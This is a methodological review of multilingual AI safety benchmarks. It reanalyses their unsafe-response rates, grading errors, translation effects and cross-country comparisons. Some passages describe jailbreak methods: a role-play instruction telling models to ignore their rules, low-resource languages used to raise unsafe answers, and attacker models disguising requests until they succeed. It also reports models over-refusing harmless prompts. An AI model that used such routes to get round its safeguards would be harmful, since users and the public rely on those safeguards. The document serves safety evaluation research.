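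Professional proofreading was cheap at this scale (3,000 dollars), but M-ALERT has about 15,000 prompts per language. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) translated each English prompt with three systems, used a quality-estimation model to pick the best version, and discarded prompts for which no version was good enough. They chose French, German, Italian and Spanish partly because good translation systems exist for them, which leaves out the languages where earlier studies had found the most trouble.

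Two newer suites concentrate on South Asia. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) created CompositeHarm in *Lost in Translation?* by translating 280 English prompts from two older benchmarks with a system built for low-resource languages, then having fluent students correct the results. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 new English prompts about caste, religion, regional politics and other subjects that matter in the region. Native speakers translated them into 12 languages with instructions to preserve intent over wording. Reviewers checked 720 of the 6,000 translations and replaced 28. IndicSafe shows that a translated suite need not be about American concerns.

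| Suite | Source language | Prompts per language | Languages | Translation | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | English | 315 | 10 | Native speakers | GPT-4, reading answers translated into English |
| XSafety | Mostly Chinese | 2,800 | 10 | Google Translate and two rounds of proofreading | ChatGPT, reading answers translated into English |
| M-ALERT | English | About 15,000 | 5 | Best of three machine translations | Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta |
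| CompositeHarm | English | 280 | 6 | Machine translation corrected by students | Llama-3.3-70B |
| IndicSafe | English | 500 | 12, plus English | Native speakers | GPT-4o |

### What the first suites found in 2023

The scores from MultiJail and XSafety are now history, but the two studies shaped most of the later work.

ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) gave unsafe answers to 2 of MultiJail's 315 English prompts, or 0.6 percent, and to an average of 10.2 percent in the other nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 3 English prompts and to an average of 6.0 percent in the other languages. Deng and colleagues grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. ChatGPT's unsafe-response rate was 4.3 percent in the high-resource group (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), 11.3 percent in the middle group (Arabic, Korean and Thai)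 and 14.9 percent in the low-resource group (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). GPT-4's rates were 3.6, 4.1 and 10.2 percent. These results are the source of the often-repeated finding that prompts in low-resource languages are about three times as likely to get unsafe answers as prompts in high-resource ones.

Each group has only three languages, so one language can change the group's average a lot. ChatGPT's rate in Bengali was 28.3 percent, so Swahili and Javanese must have averaged about 8.3 percent, which is below the average for the middle group. For GPT-4, Swahili and Javanese averaged about 8.9 percent, still well above the middle group. The steady rise in the rate from high-resource to low-resource languages therefore depends on Bengali for ChatGPT but not for GPT-4.

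Deng and colleagues also simulated a deliberate attacker by adding a popular English role-play instruction that tells the model to ignore its rules. Unsafe answers from GPT-4 rose to 28.3 percent in English and 40.7 percent in the other languages. This widened the gap from 5 to 12.5 percentage points, and they concluded that using other languages makes such attacks stronger. In log-odds, however, the gap shrank from 1.9 to 0.6. ChatGPT's gap stayed at about 9 percentage points but fell from 2.9 to 0.5 in log-odds. The English rates without the attack were so close to zero that the conclusion depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or log-odds.

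XSafety produced larger differences in the same direction. ChatGPT's unsafe-response rate was 1.0 percent in English and averaged 15.9 percent in the other nine languages. For Vicuna, an open model fine-tuned from Llama, the corresponding rates were 6.0 and 33.4 percent.

Because XSafety's prompts were originally in Chinese, they can help test whether translation explains safety gaps between languages, which English-based suites can't do. If translation tends to make prompts harder to refuse, models should do better on the Chinese originals than on the English translations. All four models did worse in Chinese, by 4.6 to 11.9 points. Translation is therefore unlikely to explain the Chinese gap, unless translating the prompts into English made them easier to refuse, perhaps by stating the harm more bluntly.

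Some of XSafety's other gaps have less to do with harmlessness. ChatGPT did worst on multiple-choice questions about physical safety. In one, the model must choose whether antifreeze or a blanket is the unsafe way to keep warm. XSafety counts "blanket" as an unsafe answer, but a model that picks it has misunderstood the question or lacks basic knowledge about the world.

Grading errors also widened the gaps. Two people graded 2,000 of ChatGPT's answers from five categories and found unsafe-response rates of 2.3 percent in English and an average of 8.5 percent in seven other languages. The automatic grader had put these rates at 2.0 and 10.4 percent, so about a quarter of the gap it measured in this sample came from grading errors.

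The XSafety study also tested a remedy, which was to tell ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language. On three of the hardest categories, this cut the average unsafe-response rate across Chinese, Russian, Japanese and French from 16.8 to 9.7 percent. The rate fell from 13.0 to 2.7 percent in Russian, but only from 23.7 to 20.3 percent in Japanese. ChatGPT evidently had some safety behaviour that Russian requests failed to trigger but an instruction to think in English could. The unsafe responses in Japanese mostly had some other cause.

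### English is not always the safest language

M-ALERT shows that English does not always score highest on safety, at least among large European languages, although the two earlier studies suggested it would. The table gives the percentage of safe answers from five of the models Friedrich and colleagues tested.

| Model | English | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.8 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 96.8 | 95.5 |
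| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-Small | 93.5 | 95.7 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.6 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| Aya-23-8B | 68.8 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 63.4 |

English is the safest language for two of these models and the least safe for two others. It went from safest to least safe between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, successive versions from the same developer.

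Much of that move comes from the propaganda category, where only 55 percent of Llama-3.1's English answers were safe, compared with 93 to 98 percent in the other languages. The overall score is an average of 32 category scores, so this one category lowers the English score by more than a point. Without it, the English score rises to 98.6, which is still the lowest of the five languages but by only 0.3 points. Mistral-Small shows the same pattern, with 46 percent of propaganda answers safe in English and at least 80 percent in every other language. These scores could mean that models write propaganda more readily in English, that the translated prompts are milder, or that Llama Guard is stricter with English text.

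Other categories have odd results in a single language. Llama-3-8B gave safe answers to 68 percent of Italian prompts about tax crime, compared with at least 93 percent in German, Spanish and French. The amount of Italian in the training data can't easily explain differences this specific. They also barely show in the overall scores, since Llama-3's Italian score is only 2.3 points below its English score.

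CompositeHarm's results fit the older pattern, but only for some of its languages. Shukla and colleagues tested three open models and asked the judge model separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The table shows the averages over the three models, in percent, with the remainder added.

| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3 | 4.7 | 56.0 |
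| Hindi | 43.8 | 6.1 | 50.1 |
| Marathi | 40.7 | 10.4 | 48.9 |
| Assamese | 29.9 | 10.2 | 59.9 |
| Gujarati | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.0 |
| Kannada | 21.4 | 21.1 | 57.5 |

Harmful answers were more than four times as common in Gujarati and Kannada as in English. Most of them came from Llama-3-8B, which gave harmful answers more than 45 percent of the time in those languages, while GPT-OSS-20B rarely wrote anything harmful in any language. Harmful answers were about as common in Hindi as in English, and the models refused slightly more often in Hindi.

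About half of all answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Some of these ignored the request. For example, when asked in Kannada for a phishing email, one model replied that Kannada is a Dravidian language and that Karnataka is known for silk and sandalwood. By the paper's own figures, answers that were neither refusals nor harmful made up 56 percent of the total in both English and Gujarati, although the paper describes them as a breakdown peculiar to Indic languages and much less common in English.

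The remainder is probably this large because half of the prompts come from MMSafetyBench, a benchmark for models that also read images. The researchers report that these prompts contributed little to either measure and mostly led to hallucinated or misdirected answers. That weakens their conclusion that realistic harms carry over between languages more moderately than deliberate attacks do, because prompts that barely work in English can't reveal much about the effect of translating them into Kannada.

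### Agreement on individual prompts

Two languages can have the same unsafe-response rate even if the model fails on entirely different requests in each. In MultiJail, Deng and colleagues also counted the requests that drew an unsafe answer in at least one of the nine languages. For ChatGPT this was 44.8 percent of requests, compared with an average rate of 10.2 percent across languages. If the failures in every language had been a subset of those in Bengali, the worst language, the figure would have been 28.3 percent. If failures in different languages had been unrelated, it would have been at least 62 percent. So the languages share some weaknesses, but an attacker who can try all nine can get unsafe answers to many more requests than the rate for any single language suggests.

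For IndicSafe, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri sent 12 translations of each prompt to ten models, and GPT-4o labelled every answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. They then calculated, for each model, the share of prompts for which the answers to all 12 translations received the same label, and the result was 12.8 percent.

A prompt counts as a disagreement even if 11 of the 12 labels match, so the paper's reading of this result, that a change of language changes the verdict in nearly 90 percent of cases, is too strong. Suppose each translation independently has an 84 percent chance of receiving the prompt's usual label. Two translations would then both receive it 71 percent of the time, all five in a set of five 42 percent of the time, and all twelve only about 12 percent of the time. Adding languages to a suite lowers exact agreement even if the model is no less consistent between any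 two of them.

To judge whether 12.8 percent is low, one needs to know what chance would produce. If a model's labels were handed out at random among its answers, the probability of twelve matching labels would be

$$P(\text{all 12 match}) = \sum_k p_k^{12}$$

where p_k is the share of that model's answers with label k. For most of the ten models this is well under 1 percent. For Grok-3, which had 84 percent of its answers labelled safe, it is about 12 percent, since a model that nearly always gets the same label will agree with itself by accident. The average over the ten models is about 1.8 percent. The observed agreement is well above that, so the models do respond to the content of the prompts in a partly consistent way.

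Noise in the grading pulls the other way. Imagine a model that behaves identically in all 12 languages, and a judge that labels each answer correctly with probability a, making its mistakes independently. The expected agreement is then about a¹²:

| Judge's accuracy | Agreement for a perfectly consistent model |
|---|---|
| 95% | 54% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 87% | 19% |
| 84% | 12% |
| 76% | 4% |

GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators with a kappa of 0.64. Given how common each label was, chance agreement would be about 34 percent, so this kappa corresponds to raw agreement of about 76 percent. If every mismatch was GPT-4o's mistake, its accuracy was 76 percent. If GPT-4o and the annotators erred independently and equally often, its accuracy was about 87 percent. The reported 12.8 percent lies between 4 and 19 percent, the table's values for these two cases, so a perfectly consistent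 set of models could have produced it.

This doesn't mean that the models were consistent. Judges probably make most of their mistakes on a minority of difficult prompts, which would leave the easy ones in full agreement. With an accuracy of 98 percent on half of the prompts and 76 percent on the other half, the average is still 87 percent, but a perfectly consistent model would reach 41 percent. In that case much of the disagreement would have to come from the models. Sending each English prompt to the models twelve times would have helped to separate the two, because it would show how much the labels vary when the language stays the same. (They would vary somewhat even with a perfect judge, since the models chose their words with some randomness.)

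The labels lower agreement further. The judge's instructions allow it to label an appropriate refusal as either "safe" or "refusal". In the paper's own Kannada examples, an answer that discouraged arson is labeled safe, while one that declined to teach shoplifting is labeled a refusal. A model that refused in all 12 languages could therefore appear inconsistent. The instructions also count factually incorrect answers as unsafe, so a wrong answer in Odia about the capital of Kerala would be labeled unsafe. The researchers also cut off every answer at 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a model needs more tokens per word in Odia than in Hindi, its Odia answers are cut off after fewer words, and the guidelines for annotators class incomplete answers as ambiguous.

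The totals by language are better evidence of real differences, because random grading errors would affect all languages about equally. Qwen1.5-7B gave ambiguous answers 30 percent of the time overall but 54 percent in Odia. Mistral-7B refused 62 percent of the harmless Punjabi prompts and 30 percent of the Bengali ones. Both are small, old models, and the newer ones varied less across languages.

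A model can be consistent across languages and still be unsafe. Of the ten models, Qwen1.5's share of safe answers varied least between languages, with a standard deviation of 4 points. But that share was under 5 percent, so it had hardly any room to vary.

### Newer models and scores at the ceiling

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, July 2026) tests more recent models on 335 categories of risk taken from laws and policies. One language model writes the prompts in English, a second translates them into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and a third critiques the translations. Human review is optional. Each category has two prompts per language, one plain and one that opens with an appeal to authority. A judge model gives 1 point for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

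The paper compares each model's English score with its score on all four languages together. This understates the gap, because the second figure includes the English prompts. With equal numbers of prompts in each language, the score outside English is

$$N = \frac{4P - E}{3}$$

where E is the English score and P the pooled one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, E is 0.65 and P is 0.53, so N is about 0.49. The published change is −0.12 but the gap between English and the other languages is −0.16. In general the true gap is a third larger than the published change.

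| Model | English | All four languages | Other three (calculated) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
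| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | +0.04 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

The average gap for these 12 models is about −0.04. With 670 prompts in English, chance alone can move a gap by roughly that much, so only Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 are clearly less safe outside English. These gaps look small compared with those of 2023, but the test includes no low-resource language, and pooling Japanese with Spanish and Portuguese could hide a problem in any one of the three. Scores differ far more between models, from 0.20 to 0.91 in English, than between languages for any one model.

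Two further models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 in every language because filters in the developers' services blocked every prompt before it reached the model. With no failures in 670 prompts per language, each service's true failure rate on prompts of this sort is probably below half a percent in every language. The scores don't show whether preference tuning carried over to Japanese, because the Japanese prompts never reached the tuned models. They also don't show how many harmless requests the filters would block, since the test contains none.

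Even without filters, perfect scores in two languages can't show that a model is equally safe in both, because the prompts may be too easy to reveal a difference. A developer can at least rule out the effect of filters by testing its model with them switched off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 does this, using harmful requests from 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), 96.65 percent of Sonnet 5's answers were harmless, compared with 97.46 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, which had a perfect score on AIR-BENCH Live. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, Sonnet 5's rate rose to 99.20 percent, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 0.59 to 1.54 percent. Such scores don't improve with every release. Anthropic reports in a later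 card that Claude Mythos 5.1 gives undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models.

The Sonnet 5 results combine all seven languages into one unsafe-response rate of 3.35 percent. The card's section on these tests doesn't give the number of prompts in each language or state whether Anthropic translated them from English or had people write them locally. If the languages had equal numbers of prompts, the combined rate could mean about 3 percent in every language, or 1 percent in six languages and 17 percent in Hindi. Anthropic could probably determine which from data it already has, since a margin of error of 0.15 points implies more than 10,000 graded answers. When Sonnet 5 scored a point below its predecessor, Anthropic traced the drop mainly to advice about illegal drugs that sometimes included doses, but it gives no similar breakdown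 by language.

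## Locally written and adapted prompt suites

In South Korea, some fraudsters specialise in stealing jeonse, the large lump-sum deposits that tenants can pay. A test translated from English is unlikely to include a request for help with this fraud, because the English prompt writers had no reason to think of it. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues make a similar point in *SEA-SafeguardBench* about Southeast Asia, where particular concerns include politically sensitive speech and region-specific misinformation. Harm can also depend on a single expression, such as "little monkey", which is an affectionate name for a child in some languages but very offensive in Persian.

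A locally written suite can include all of this because its writers start from the local language and setting. An adapted suite is a compromise in which a translator preserves the content of the English request but replaces, say, an American agency with its local counterpart.

Both kinds of suite are more relevant, but their results are harder to compare across languages. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5 percent of blunt harmful requests and 20 percent of well-disguised ones, in English and Hindi alike. If disguised requests make up a fifth of the English prompts and three-fifths of the Hindi ones, the unsafe-response rates will be 8 and 14 percent, a gap that comes entirely from the prompts. Testers can match the topics and the number of prompts in each language, but matching their difficulty is hard because the usual evidence of difficulty is how often models fail, which is also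 what the test is meant to measure.

### Global and local harms in eight languages

For the Aya Red-teaming prompts, Aakanksha and colleagues gave native speakers a list of nine harm categories and let them choose the prompts' length and tone. The speakers wrote between 782 and 1,009 prompts in each of eight languages: Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. They also translated each prompt into English and labelled its harm as global or local.

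The share of prompts labeled local ranges from 19 percent in Arabic to 49 percent in Filipino. This range probably reflects differences in how the writers applied the label more than differences between the places. Their instructions classed a question about consuming marijuana as local, because many countries allow it, and a question about building a bomb as global. The instructions also included a warning that many earlier submissions had got this label wrong.

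The writers might differ in how harmful they made their prompts, so the researchers built a second test set to compare languages fairly by machine-translating the English prompts into the other languages. They used the original prompts to compare global and local harms.

They then tuned an early version of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, in six of the eight languages, leaving out Filipino and Serbian because the model doesn't support them. To make the safety examples, they took 50 global and 50 local prompts from each language and had another model, Command R+, write variations, for a total of 5,457 examples. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. In the main experiments, these examples made up 15 percent of the training data, and the rest was ordinary requests.

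Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers reduced harmful answers by about the same amount with or without DPO afterward. Adding DPO made more of a difference to helpfulness. On ordinary requests, GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 67.4 percent of the time, and the model trained with both stages 71 percent of the time. When the researchers applied DPO without fine-tuning first, the model gave more harmful answers, and GPT-4 preferred it to the original only 48 percent of the time.

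The benefits varied by language. On the original prompts, DPO after fine-tuning removed 79.0 percent of harmful answers in Arabic and 72.4 percent in Hindi, but only 32.1 percent in French, where harmful answers to local prompts increased. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that tuning helps most in languages that the original model had seen little of. French also has a larger share of local prompts than Arabic, 45 percent against 19, but this can't explain such a large difference, because local harms fell only slightly less than global ones overall. The French prompts may also differ in ways that the local and global labels don't capture.

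The researchers repeated the training with only global examples and with only local ones to test whether safety carries over from one kind of harm to the other. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers. The first row is calculated from the published reductions.

| Safety examples in training | Fine-tuning, local prompts | Fine-tuning, global prompts | With DPO, local prompts | With DPO, global prompts |
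|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.3 | 36.1 | 26.3 | 36.1 |
| Global only | 11.4 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 10.9 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.5 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training only on global examples removed more than half of the harmful answers to local prompts. Training only on local examples reduced harmful answers to global prompts more than training on global examples did. This is encouraging for a developer who can't collect examples of every local harm, but it shows transfer between kinds of harm, not between languages, because the training data covered all six languages every time.

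The original model appears to have been safer on local prompts than on global ones, with 26.3 percent of its answers graded harmful compared with 36.1 percent. This difference may not be real, because GPT-4 did the grading and may overlook harms that depend on local knowledge. When native speakers graded a sample, they judged 56.7 percent of the original model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 judged only 30.8 percent harmful. After DPO, the figures were 30.5 and 14.4 percent. The researchers describe the agreement between human and GPT-4 labels as high, but DPO reduced harmful answers by 46 percent according to the human labels and by 53 percent according to GPT-4's. They report this comparison only for global and local prompts combined, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 missed more of the local harms.

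### Mixing sources, and starting from local rules

In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined translated, adapted and native material in 45,000 items covering 12 languages, from Hungarian to Malay. They took native text from online forums and social media, and asked native speakers to find culturally specific material. Two guard models then filtered the collection for harmful content. This filter works against the purpose of collecting native text, because the suite may lack the slurs and allusions that guard models don't detect.

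The adapted prompts were translated from English. A language model then listed the errors in each translation and rated whether it would still work as a safety test. A model rewrote the weak ones, and human reviewers corrected the results. Names, addresses, currencies and idioms all had to fit the new language, and the instructions allowed a prompt to become more harmful but never less. This rule prevents translators from softening the test, but because severity can only drift upward, the adapted prompts are probably somewhat more harmful on average than their English originals. A model may refuse them more readily if the harm is more obvious, or do more damage if it answers.

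Ning and colleagues combined two tests into a vulnerability score, on which lower is better. In one, the model picks out the unsafe prompts from a list, and in the other it responds to them. English was the best language for only four of the nine models, although they write that most models did significantly better in English than in other languages. Newer models have since replaced all nine. GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English and 30.5 in Hungarian. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English, 28.3 in Hungarian and 5.9 in Thai, though in Thai it also tended to treat harmless prompts as unsafe.

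The paper reports results by language and by type of harm, but not by the origin of the prompts. The models may have scored badly in Hungarian because they were less safe in it, or because its native prompts were harder than its translated ones. Separate scores for translated, adapted and native prompts would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Prompt suites can also be built from local law. For *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI from 13 jurisdictions. They used GPT-5 to extract safety rules from the original-language texts, article by article. Language models then wrote requests that break each rule and closely matched requests that respect it. The suite has 51,000 items in 13 language settings (French is counted separately for France and Canada), and none was machine-translated.

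The suite's rules are local, but language models wrote its prompts. Five models labelled each item, and the researchers kept the items on which at least four agreed. Native speakers checked 80 items per language, and their judgements matched the labels 81.6 percent of the time.

BabelSafe tests guard models, not chat models, so it can't show whether preference tuning transfers. Its results do illustrate a problem common to local suites: it is hard to separate the effect of local content from that of other changes to the prompts. One guard model, PolyGuard-Qwen, caught 67 percent of the simplest rule-breaking requests. It caught only 21 percent of a second version that added local institutions and customs but also disguised each request as a professional or bureaucratic inquiry. That disguise would make the requests harder to catch in any language. The paper has no translated prompts for comparison,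 so the effect of the local content remains unknown.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B still caught 72 percent of the second version, but it had the advantage of receiving the relevant local rule with each request. Most of the other guard models did not receive the rule, which may partly explain their difficulty.

### XL-SafetyBench, step by step

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers ten country-language pairs, such as Türkiye and Turkish. Each pair has 450 harmful prompts and 100 cultural scenarios, for a total of 5,500 cases.

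1. They chose 50 types of harm in five categories. Half are the same in every country, such as voice phishing, and half are specific to the country, such as jeonse fraud. A language model with web search proposed the country-specific types, a second model checked them, and two native speakers rated the candidates to select the final 25.
2. For each type, a model wrote 16 requests in the local language. A judge model shortlisted four, and the native speakers chose three. Even the requests about shared harms refer to local details such as banks and messaging apps.
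3. An attacker model disguised each of the 150 requests until it had a version that worked on each of three probe models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash). This gave 450 prompts.

The two annotators for each country had lived there for at least 15 years and worked independently. Either could veto an item. They agreed on more than 92 percent of the yes-or-no questions but only moderately on how specific a harm was to their country. Half of the 20 annotators were also authors of the paper.

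Each cultural scenario is an ordinary request with a breach of local custom or law hidden in it. For example, a user in Türkiye might ask for help with a larger task and mention a plan to throw away bread, which is disrespectful there. The cultural-sensitivity rate is the share of relevant answers in which the model recognises the breach. The table gives the averages, in percent, for ten leading models from several developers.

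| Country and language | Unsafe-response rate | Cultural-sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 34.5 | 69.5 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 38.7 | 52.9 |
| Türkiye, Turkish | 39.1 | 38.5 |
| India, Hindi | 42.2 | 37.7 |
| France, French | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Germany, German | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| Japan, Japanese | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Spain, Spanish | 48.3 | 47.2 |
| South Korea, Korean | 52.8 | 59.8 |
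| UAE, Arabic | 57.0 | 44.1 |

The rates are high partly because every prompt is a disguised attack, and partly because the suite counts answers that give partial or indirect guidance as unsafe, even when they do no direct harm. The share of prompts that drew unsafe answers ranged from 2.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8 percent for Mistral Large 3.

The UAE has the highest unsafe-response rate for seven of the ten models, so its position doesn't depend on one or two of them. The United States has the lowest average rate, but its lead is less secure. Grok 4.20 answered 3.1 percent of the American prompts unsafely and at least 21 percent of those for every other country. Without Grok, the American average is 38.0 percent, less than 2 points below those of Indonesia and Türkiye. Llama 4 Maverick had its lowest unsafe-response rate on the UAE prompts, at 68.7 percent, compared with 94.0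 percent on the American ones.

General ability in a language doesn't explain the ranking. On a multilingual knowledge test, the ten models were almost as accurate in Turkish as in Arabic (84.5 and 84.7 percent), but their unsafe-response rates in the two languages differed by 18 percentage points.

The unsafe-response rate was only slightly higher for country-specific harms (45.3 percent) than for shared ones (44.2 percent). This is weak evidence about translation, because Choi and colleagues also wrote the requests about shared harms locally. Comparing the local requests with translated versions of the same requests would have been a better test.

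In the cultural scenarios, the models recognised the problem 83.2 percent of the time on average when a user raised the sensitive point directly, but only 49.9 percent when the same point was buried in a larger task. The buried versions are also longer, which may account for some of the drop. Grok fell from 83.9 to 25.4 percent and GPT-5.4 only from 84.9 to 64.4, so two models with nearly the same knowledge of customs can differ greatly in how often they apply it. The models did worst on symbolic taboos, such as unlucky numbers and unsuitable gifts, and best on legal risks.

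South Korea has the second-highest cultural-sensitivity rate but also the second-highest unsafe-response rate. Across the ten models, the safer ones were usually more culturally aware, with a correlation of −0.74 between the two rates. But three open-weight models largely account for that result, and the correlation among the other seven was only −0.27, which could easily be due to chance.

### Two limits on comparing countries

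XL-SafetyBench pairs each language with only one country, such as Arabic with the UAE and Spanish with Spain. The 22.5-point gap between the UAE and the United States could therefore come from the Arabic language, from the harms and institutions of the UAE, or both. Choi and colleagues propose testing countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

As a partial check, they also gave the models English versions of the cultural scenarios for seven of the countries. The average cultural-sensitivity rate was 47.5 percent in both English and the local languages. The models did slightly better in the local language for France, Germany and Spain, and slightly better in English for India, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. Switching languages changed no country's score by more than 6.3 points, while the scores for South Korea and Türkiye are 21 points apart. Most of the variation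 in cultural sensitivity therefore seems to come from the scenarios rather than the prompt language. The paper has no such check for the harmful prompts.

The other limit is that every harmful prompt in the suite was selected because it worked on a probe model. Suppose weak disguises work on the probe model in Arabic, but only elaborate ones work in English. The attacker model will then stop at weak disguises in Arabic and continue in English until it finds stronger ones. A new model that resists attacks equally well in both languages will do worse on the English prompts because they are stronger attacks. This selection can shrink or reverse a real gap between languages. It could also exaggerate one if the attacks found in one language work on many models and those found in another work only on the probe.

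Selection may also disadvantage some developers' models more than others. The gap between the UAE and the United States averages 42 points for the four OpenAI and Google models and 9 points for the other six. Models related to those four served as probes, so weaknesses shared with the probes could explain the larger gap. The scale could also explain it, because five of the other six models score at most 4 percent or at least 94 percent on the American prompts, and differences in percentage points tend to be small near either end.

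### Low scores without refusals

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries, three for each country except the United States. Some had low unsafe-response rates because their answers were irrelevant or incoherent. The Hausa tests of Qwen2.5 had the same problem, since the model got a perfect refusal score but could barely write the language.

XL-SafetyBench classifies each answer as unsafe, a proper refusal or non-engagement (an irrelevant answer). Across the 27 models, the correlation between the unsafe-response rate and the non-engagement rate was −0.81, so models with fewer unsafe answers tended to have more irrelevant ones.

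Part of this correlation is built into the categories. The three rates must add up to 100 percent, so when one rises, the others have to fall. If all three rates had the same variance v and every pair had the same covariance c, the variance of their sum would be

$$3v + 6c = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

Because the rates have a constant sum, every pair would have a correlation of −0.5 if they all varied equally, even if no model's poor command of a language was hiding its unsafe behaviour. The observed correlation of −0.81 is stronger, but real rates don't vary equally, so −0.5 is only a rough guide to what the categories produce by themselves.

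The individual models are better evidence. The table gives the percentages for the seven local models with unsafe-response rates below 35 percent.

| Model | Country | Unsafe | Non-engagement | Proper refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0 | 62.9 | 29.1 |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 17.6 | 54.4 | 28.0 |
| Kumru-2B | Türkiye | 17.6 | 44.7 | 37.7 |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2 | 72.7 | 3.1 |
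| SOLAR-100B | South Korea | 32.0 | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| Iberian-7B | Spain | 32.9 | 27.1 | 40.0 |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7 | 1.6 | 63.7 |

Param2 ranks above Sarvam-105B in the first column, but it properly refused 3 percent of the prompts, compared with 64 percent for Sarvam-105B. CroissantLLM's score is also doubtful because the researchers excluded 100 of its 450 answers, nearly all for prompts that were too long for the model. If those answers had counted as unsafe, its rate would have been 28 percent.

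The ten leading models almost never failed to engage, so failure to engage can't explain why their scores differ between countries. Focusing on the local language didn't bring much cultural awareness either. The best of the 27 local models, South Korea's EXAONE-236B, recognised the problem in 30 percent of the Korean scenarios, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 89 percent.

### Changing the language and the setting separately

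Varying language and country independently can separate their effects, which XL-SafetyBench leaves combined. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) does this for English and Korean with 1,235 requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive security information. Of these, 565 don't depend on any place and exist in an English and a Korean version. The other 670 mention particular institutions, people or sites and exist in four versions, which combine each language with an American and a Korean setting.

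Native Korean speakers translated the prompts and replaced American references with comparable Korean ones, such as an American military test site with a Korean one. They then translated the prompts back into English to check that the intent had not changed. Another benchmark, LoDNA, also pairs literal prompts with local ones.

The score reflects how much harmful content an answer contains. Each request comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would include. A panel of three judge models answers these questions, and the score for one answer is

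$$r = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where y_i is 1 if the answer contains item i and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight w_i runs from 1 to 3 with the severity of the harm. A refusal scores 0. The risk score of a model is its average over all requests.

Four versions make it possible to calculate several effects. Take an invented model with these risk scores:

| | American setting | Korean setting |
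|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 36 |
| Korean | 30 | 29 |

A translated suite has only the first column, and finds that Korean lowers the score by 10 points. Comparing an American suite in English with a Korean suite in Korean would give a difference of 11 points, from 40 to 29, and no way to divide it between language and setting. All four scores together show that Korean lowers the score by 10 points in the American setting but only 7 in the Korean one. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

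$$I = \big[S_{\text{En,US}} - S_{\text{Ko,US}}\big] - \big[S_{\text{En,KR}} - S_{\text{Ko,KR}}\big]$$

S is the risk score for a given language and setting, and here I is 3. If I were zero, a translated suite would correctly measure the language effect in the Korean setting too.

Lee and colleagues tested 14 models, four of them Korean, and found that Korean settings lowered risk scores on average, though they had expected local settings to get past safeguards designed around Western examples. For requests that don't depend on a place, writing in Korean lowered the risk score by about 10 points on average, and 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean. For requests that do depend on a place, changing the setting from American to Korean lowered the score by about 4 points on average, and every model scored lower with the Korean setting when the request was in English.

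The interaction was clear in only two models, K-EXAONE (7.7 points) and Kanana 2 (7.0 points), for which language mattered less when the setting was Korean. Both models are Korean, but the other two Korean models showed no clear interaction. For most models, a translated suite would therefore have estimated the language effect reasonably well but missed the effect of the setting.

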